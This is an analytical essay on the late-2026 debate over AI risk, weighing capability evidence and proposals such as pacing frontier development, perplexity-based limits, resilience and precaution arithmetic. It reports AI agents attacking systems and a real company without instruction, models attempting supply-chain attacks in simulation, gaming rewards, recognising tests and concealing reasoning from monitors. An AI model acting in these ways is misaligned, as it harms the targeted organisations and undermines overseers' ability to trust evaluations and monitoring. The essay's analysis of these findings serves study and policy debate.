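OpenAI says that Astra took no part in the attack and is its best-aligned model so far. In one evaluation, OpenAI used ExploitGym's hardest tasks and left tempting targets within reach to see whether a model would attack the systems around the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors raised 34 serious flags against Astra and 73 against Sol. Astra's rate, about one in 1,600, is low but would still produce more than 600 serious flags in a million tasks.

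A test by AISI was less reassuring. In a simulation, Astra attempted attacks on the makers of open-source software, according to Socket.

OpenAI's own tests may also overstate how well Astra behaves, since a model may behave well because it recognises a test. After release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish reliability elsewhere. Astra's chain of thought is also harder to monitor than Sol's, so reading it is a weaker check on these results.

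### How the evidence compares

The evidence that better reasoning adds to danger is strongest for cyberattacks. AISI, Irregular and OpenAI used different tests, and all found that models had rapidly become much better at many-step work that used to require an expert. The main uncertainty is how well the models would do against defenders who are watching and can respond.

Agents broke into a real company without anyone directing them to, which proves more conclusively than any simulation could that AI systems can exceed their instructions. One incident under reduced safeguards can't show how often this will happen, and later tests of Astra don't settle whether the problem is shrinking. The harm also fell far short of many deaths or the loss of an essential service.

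Biology has the weakest evidence and probably the worst possible outcome. Hong and colleagues' trial measured how well novices did practical laboratory work, but it used old models and had too few successes for a firm conclusion. OpenAI tested a newer model, but only on its answers to questions. A trial with current models would do more to settle the matter than another set of questions, particularly if it included people with some laboratory training, who can better recognise a wrong answer and use a right one.

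## How observers argue from the gains to risk or to hype

A better laboratory trial would settle a question of fact but not most of the dispute. People who accept the same measurements still disagree about whether companies should stop training models, slow down, or leave the models alone and repair everyone's software. This is because each person adds further assumptions, which are often the weakest part of the argument.

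### Slowing down so that oversight can catch up

Anthropic's chief executive made the best-known case for slowing down in September 2026. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has advanced much faster, mainly because models help to build their successors.
2. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents will attack targets nobody told them to attack. A more capable swarm that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage.
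3. Researchers could use extra time to make the models much safer.
4. Companies and governments can slow down together without giving up their commercial position or the American lead over China.
5. Developers should therefore improve their models more slowly, though they need not stop training them.

Amodei doesn't think this argument would have worked in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so he compares studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

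METR's investigation supports the first premise, at least for Anthropic and for well-specified tasks. The second premise combines a real event with a forecast. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for that timeline. According to *New AI model left hidden notes for itself* (2025), an AFP article published by BNN Bloomberg, he predicted in 2023 that AI would reach human-level thinking in two to three years, then moved the date to 2026 or 2027. By his own later estimate, he was about a year too early. An error of that size matters for the botnet forecast, which covers only a year.

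The fourth premise is the weakest. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. That condition limits how much time American companies can give up on their own. If their lead were nine months, they could give up at most nine months on their own, so the "extra year or two" would require China's agreement.

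In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. The group wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and it wants governments to negotiate an international slowdown. It would support resuming development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

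The day before, Amodei (2026) had rejected a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes careful developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Instead of a pause, he proposes laws that require risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside each company, along with speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely.

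Amodei and the people who want a pause disagree mainly over whether careful work can make the risk very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that it can without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that the same approach will be enough for much more intelligent ones. No benchmark can settle this, since nobody has such a system to test. METR's data can show that time is short, but they don't measure how long the careful work would take.

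### Pachocki's common limits

Companies that agreed to slow down would still have to decide when, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed a way to do so. In September he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, according to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026). In November he suggested that developers agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow.

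Because nobody can predict which abilities will appear as perplexity falls, a developer may not be testing for the one that matters. According to the Free Press Journal, Pachocki expects current auditing methods to become less effective because models are becoming more aware of when they are being tested or trained. He expects AI to help with safety research, but not fast enough to keep up with a possible acceleration in text prediction.

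A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently. A company could therefore stay under a computing limit and still build a far better model. A perplexity limit would apply however the company improved the model, including by having AI do the research.

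The main defect of a limit on perplexity is that it misses progress made in training after the text-prediction stage. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would have restricted text-prediction training, which was not improving, and allowed nearly all of OpenAI's gains up to late 2025.

Developers could also change the score without changing the model's ability by switching to a different token vocabulary. Measuring loss per character would remove this loophole, but companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had used in training.

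Pachocki's "other measurements" could cover progress after text prediction, though he hasn't specified them. So far, his proposal only outlines the form an agreement might take. PYMNTS notes that he has set no first limit or date, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* points out that he doesn't say who would verify compliance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea, but no rival had signed up when Infobae covered it a day later.

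### What employees told Axios

On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen unnamed people, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI consider some unreleased models too powerful to release safely. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, these sources worried that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their rewards and that models increasingly conceal their reasoning. Some thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

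In response to the concerns, OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. In a reply that IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reproduces, Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back models, even to its own disadvantage, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed text-prediction training for a recent model to strengthen security.

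Two dozen people are enough to establish that the fear exists inside the companies, but not how common it is, since worried employees have more reason than contented ones to call a journalist. Their concern about gamed rewards has independent support, because the Hugging Face investigation documented such behaviour. Outsiders have less evidence for the claim that unreleased models write misleading explanations to satisfy their monitors. OpenAI has admitted that Astra's chain of thought reveals less than its predecessors' did, but that doesn't show that the model is trying to mislead anyone.

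Anthropic's official estimate of the risk is much lower. In August the company raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and said it would not release an internal system called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The two assessments are compatible because the company was rating the models it had, while the employees were partly worried about the ones it would train next.

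### Capable models, slow effects

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor accept that the models are capable and improving. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. Even after a method has been invented and built into products, organisations are slow to change how they work because people have to retrain, rewrite procedures and, in a hospital or power station, prove that the new system is safe. They argue that this delay gives society time to notice and correct mistakes.

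Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should build resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm no matter who causes it. They oppose trying to confine powerful AI to a few approved companies because that would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed.

The slow spread of AI through ordinary firms fits their account, as does the behaviour of consumers. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, observes that 90% or more of OpenAI's users don't pay and that people who use a product a couple of times a week have not changed their lives. OpenAI calls the difference between what its models can do and what people do with them a "capability gap". Evans thinks the company uses this term to avoid admitting that it hasn't found a product most people need.

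The argument is weakest where it infers from slow adoption that there is plenty of time. An average over all firms is a poor guide to the fastest adopters, which include the AI companies themselves and may include criminals. A bank can spend three years approving an AI system that a gang uses against it in the first month. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system's power depends on the access people grant it, but the agents at Hugging Face took access without permission.

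They reply that resilience also works against fast attackers. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so they would put the defences outside the model, in email filters, bank checks and well-maintained software. These defences help whichever model the attacker uses. Restrictions on a single model don't work for long in any case. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, the company's Logan Graham expected other companies to match it in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

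Anthropic let more than 40 organisations use Mythos Preview before anyone else, which shows that delay and resilience can work together. A restriction is much more useful if defenders repair their systems while it lasts. Many can't do so in six months, so Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence about slow organisations is a problem for their remedy.

Kapoor's lack of surprise at METR's November results suggests that 2026 has not changed his view.

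### Doubts about the method

Other sceptics think today's training has limits that more of it won't remove. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) notes that AI companies pay for exercises that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that these exercises are pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, as a new employee does, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. The companies' spending suggests that they expect models to keep learning poorly from experience.

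Dwarkesh considers two replies. The first is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every customer's copy learn it separately, which he accepts for basic tools such as browsers. The second is that the exercises will produce an automated AI researcher, and that a million copies of it will then discover how to make machines learn as people do. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve for most of a century.

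His argument is about when AI could do all human work, and he expects explosive progress in the long run. It is much less reassuring about the next few years. A model doesn't need to learn like a person to break into a computer network, because current training suits tasks with quick feedback like this one. The Riemann proof also weakens the claim that a model that cannot learn on the job cannot contribute to hard research, although the model had help from a checker and an expert.

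Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Gary Marcus have made related arguments for years, so anyone can compare their predictions with what happened. In January 2022, LeCun said that text alone would never teach a model, not even a "GPT-5000", that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within just over a year.

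LeCun has also argued that compounding errors must ruin long answers. If each token had a 1% chance of introducing an unrecoverable error, a 1,000-token answer would almost never be correct. Yet DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote thousands of tokens per problem and got 78% of a hard mathematics competition right. For a chain of 5,000 tokens, that success rate would require no more than about one unrecoverable error per 20,000 tokens. Most errors turned out to be recoverable because models can go back and correct them. LeCun's argument fits long lists of puzzle moves better, where the models correct themselves less.

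Marcus has been more accurate about the flaws of language models than about how far they would progress. He published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Most readers took the title to mean that progress was stalling, which it was not. But he also predicted that the models would remain unreliable, and he recommended combining neural networks with software that follows explicit rules. A model that writes proofs for Lean to check or runs its own code is arguably such a combination.

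LeCun regards fears of an AI takeover as overblown. "I think capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", he says in a quotation from TVW, because AI will control so much of the information people receive. More capable AI would increase that danger.

### Alarm as advertising

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. An essay in Prospect objects less to the estimate than to the deference it received. Television interviewers were stunned, and few people asked what Hubinger based it on.

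In its strongest form, the argument is that people who call AI a saviour and people who call it a destroyer both describe it as immensely powerful, and that the companies selling it benefit from either message. On this view, journalists treat those companies' employees as the natural experts and label the companies' critics sceptics. Because public attention is limited, fear of a future superintelligence displaces concern about present harms, such as copied work, floods of low-quality text, energy use, lost jobs and the growing power of a few firms. Proponents conclude that regulators should start with these harms and consult a much wider range of experts.

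Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Prospect that "many different kinds of expertise" are needed to counter that power. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, writes that regulation built around "a future fantasy" would distract from where the real power lies.

At a briefing described in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026), Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded Spain's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, said that talking about models as if they were people makes them seem powerful and autonomous to investors and customers. He argued that it also helps companies avoid blame. If an AI is said to have "escaped", people can blame it instead of the company that set it impossible tasks on a badly isolated system. Senén Barro of the University of Santiago de Compostela said at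 the same event that the companies, not the AI, were getting out of hand.

The claim that alarm is mainly promotion is the hardest part to defend. Many of the warnings come from people with nothing to sell. Prospect itself mentions Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, long before ChatGPT. Mythos Preview is a more direct test. When Anthropic withheld the model, sceptics called the decision hype to attract investment, according to the summary in AInauten's *'Too powerful for the public'*. Britain's AI Security Institute then tested the model and confirmed a large advance, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed the same simulated attack. Anthropic may well have welcomed the publicity, but its description of the model was broadly right.

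It is also unclear whether attention to severe risks displaces attention to present ones. An audit of a company's most powerful model doesn't prevent a court from hearing a copyright case. Parliaments have limited time, so displacement could still happen, but showing it would require comparing what legislators did before and after the alarm about severe risks.

Critics of the alarm can drop the claim that it is promotion and keep most of their position. They can accept every measurement of Astra's hacking ability and still object that the companies choose which dangers to discuss, which documents to redact and which outsiders to admit. That objection is about who governs AI, which benchmarks don't measure.

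### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments can seldom wait for these arguments to end. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and whose second edition appeared in February 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities can change quickly, while good evidence about their effects takes time to collect. If a government acts early, its rules may turn out to be useless or harmful, but if it waits for proof, the harm may happen first.

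In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes the same point about speed by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, a wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Treebeard needs a full day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest.

The main weakness of the dilemma as an argument for action is that speed alone doesn't determine what a government should do. The same reasoning could support an audit requirement, a ban on open models or a halt to all training. People who use it need another rule for choosing, usually to prefer measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and likely to produce better evidence. Mandatory incident reporting meets all three conditions, whereas a permanent ban on open models meets none, because the companies and research groups it closed would not come back when the law changed.

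Timing the stronger measures is harder. A government can write them in advance and tie them to a test result, for example by requiring tighter security once a model can attack defended networks without help. But if the test is poor, the measures will take effect too late or in response to the wrong thing. METR's exhausted task suite and the flat stretch in OpenAI's perplexity chart show how easily a good metric can stop tracking what people care about.

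### What a speaker's interest changes

Anthropic and OpenAI have had commercial reasons to manage how dangerous they sound. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to reassure investors about growth and governments about risk. Tangermann's *Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?* (2026) quotes the journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols, who suspects that a slowdown would save the leading companies money on research and stop smaller rivals from catching up. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model companies stand to gain from stricter scrutiny of open ones.

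An interest of this kind makes a warning less informative. Suppose that 10 out of 100 new models are dangerous, and that a candid company would warn about 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones. It would issue 8 correct warnings and 18 false ones, so a warning would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 31% (8 / 26). If the company gained from alarm and warned about 60% of the harmless models, it would issue 54 false warnings, and a warning would raise the chance only to 13% (8 / 62). If it warned about harmless models as often as dangerous ones, a warning would leave the chance at 10%.

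Even a worthless warning leaves the chance at 10%, so it is not evidence that the model is safe. A motive to exaggerate doesn't prove exaggeration. The discount applies to testimony, not to results that other people can reproduce. Many people compiled Alpöge's proof, and AISI ran its own attacks on its own simulated network. Company measurements fall somewhere in between, because a company can report true figures but choose which ones to publish.

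AI companies also have reasons not to raise alarm. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price on the day Axios reported the employees' fears, though the whole market fell sharply that month and the drop may have been unrelated. Still, an admission that hurts the speaker deserves extra weight, and OpenAI gained nothing obvious by announcing that its flagship model had become harder to monitor.

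People who dismiss the danger also have interests. A company that gives away its models loses if governments restrict them, and a critic with a newsletter needs readers. Rejecting claims because the people making them have a motive would mean rejecting nearly every claim in this dispute.

### The arithmetic of precaution

Many people who want stronger rules argue that even a small chance of a very large loss justifies a good deal of spending to reduce it, without claiming that a disaster is likely. A measure is worth up to p × r × L, where p is the chance of the loss, r is the share of that risk the measure removes, and L is the size of the loss.

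| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Share of the risk removed | Worth paying up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 units | one half | 10 units |
| 0.1% | 1,000 units | one half | 0.5 units |
| 2% | 1,000 units | one twentieth | 1 unit |
| 0.002% | 1,000,000 units | one half | 10 units |

The top row shows why precaution, like buying fire insurance, doesn't require certainty. The measure is worth 10 units even though there is a 98% chance that the loss would never have occurred.

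Critics dispute every number in the sum, beginning with the chance that AI destroys humanity. In June 2025, Elon Musk put it at 20% and Amodei at 10% to 25%, according to Holod's *СМИ* (2025), which relays an Axios article. The article's writers asked whether anyone would board an aeroplane with such odds. But engineers can calculate the odds of a crash from records of past flights, and no such record exists for superintelligence. Surveys of researchers don't make up for the missing data. In TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, cites a median of about 10% from a survey of AI researchers. In the large survey of late 2023, the median was 5% or 10% depending on how the question was worded.

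The effect of the measure is just as uncertain. If a slowdown gave researchers another year but they learned little, it would belong in the third row. If it let a more careless developer take the lead, r would be negative, and the measure would not be worth taking, however small the sacrifice. Amodei's condition about China and the AI Futures Project's demand for a treaty both aim to keep r positive.

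The argument for precaution also leaves out the harm that precautions can do. A newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*, blames exaggerated fear of nuclear power for millions of deaths from the pollution of other fuels. Historians may dispute that number, but precautions can kill people. If advanced AI would be worth 5 units a year and a measure delays it by two years, the delay loses 10 units, which cancels the whole gain in the top row. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so on his own view every year of delay does great harm.

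As the last row of the table shows, a probability a thousand times smaller gives the same result if the assumed loss is a thousand times larger. With a large enough imagined disaster, the formula would justify almost any sacrifice to avoid a danger whose probability nobody can distinguish from zero. Using it sensibly therefore requires some evidence for p that doesn't come from the size of L. Such evidence exists for cyberattacks, since models have carried out the steps in tests and agents have broken into real companies. Estimates of extinction risk still lack it and rest mostly on argument.

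The case for cheap measures depends much less on these disagreements. Suppose a system of outside evaluators costs 0.1 units. If there is a 2% chance of losing 1,000 units, the system is worth its cost if it removes 1/200 of the risk. If the chance is 0.1%, it has to remove 1/10, which is still plausible. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of 20 would never agree on a pause, but they could both vote for the evaluators.

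### Where the camps agree

Outside checks on the companies have the broadest support. Amodei wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, wants both a government agency that understands the technology well enough to question the companies and third-party audits backed by legal liability. Mowshowitz calls on every leading company to publish its perplexity scores. Barro, quoted by SMC Spain, says a lack of transparency makes it hard for academics to follow what the companies do.

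Few skeptics of existential risk deny the danger from cyberattacks. Barro sees no basis for claiming that humanity is close to an existential risk, but he thinks the models' ability and autonomy are a reason to worry about cybersecurity and the lack of rules. The Prospect essay is scornful about talk of extinction but says that people with bad intentions could use AI to disrupt essential internet services. It adds that AI might also help them with biological weapons, though that would probably be difficult.

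People on different sides of the dispute also share a distrust of concentrated power. LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor, and the critics of the alarm all fear a few companies controlling the technology, and Toner doesn't want either industry or government to have full control. This distrust starts to divide people who agree on outside checks. An evaluator whom Anthropic invites in, and whose report Anthropic can redact, may satisfy someone mainly worried about a misaligned model but won't satisfy someone mainly worried about Anthropic.
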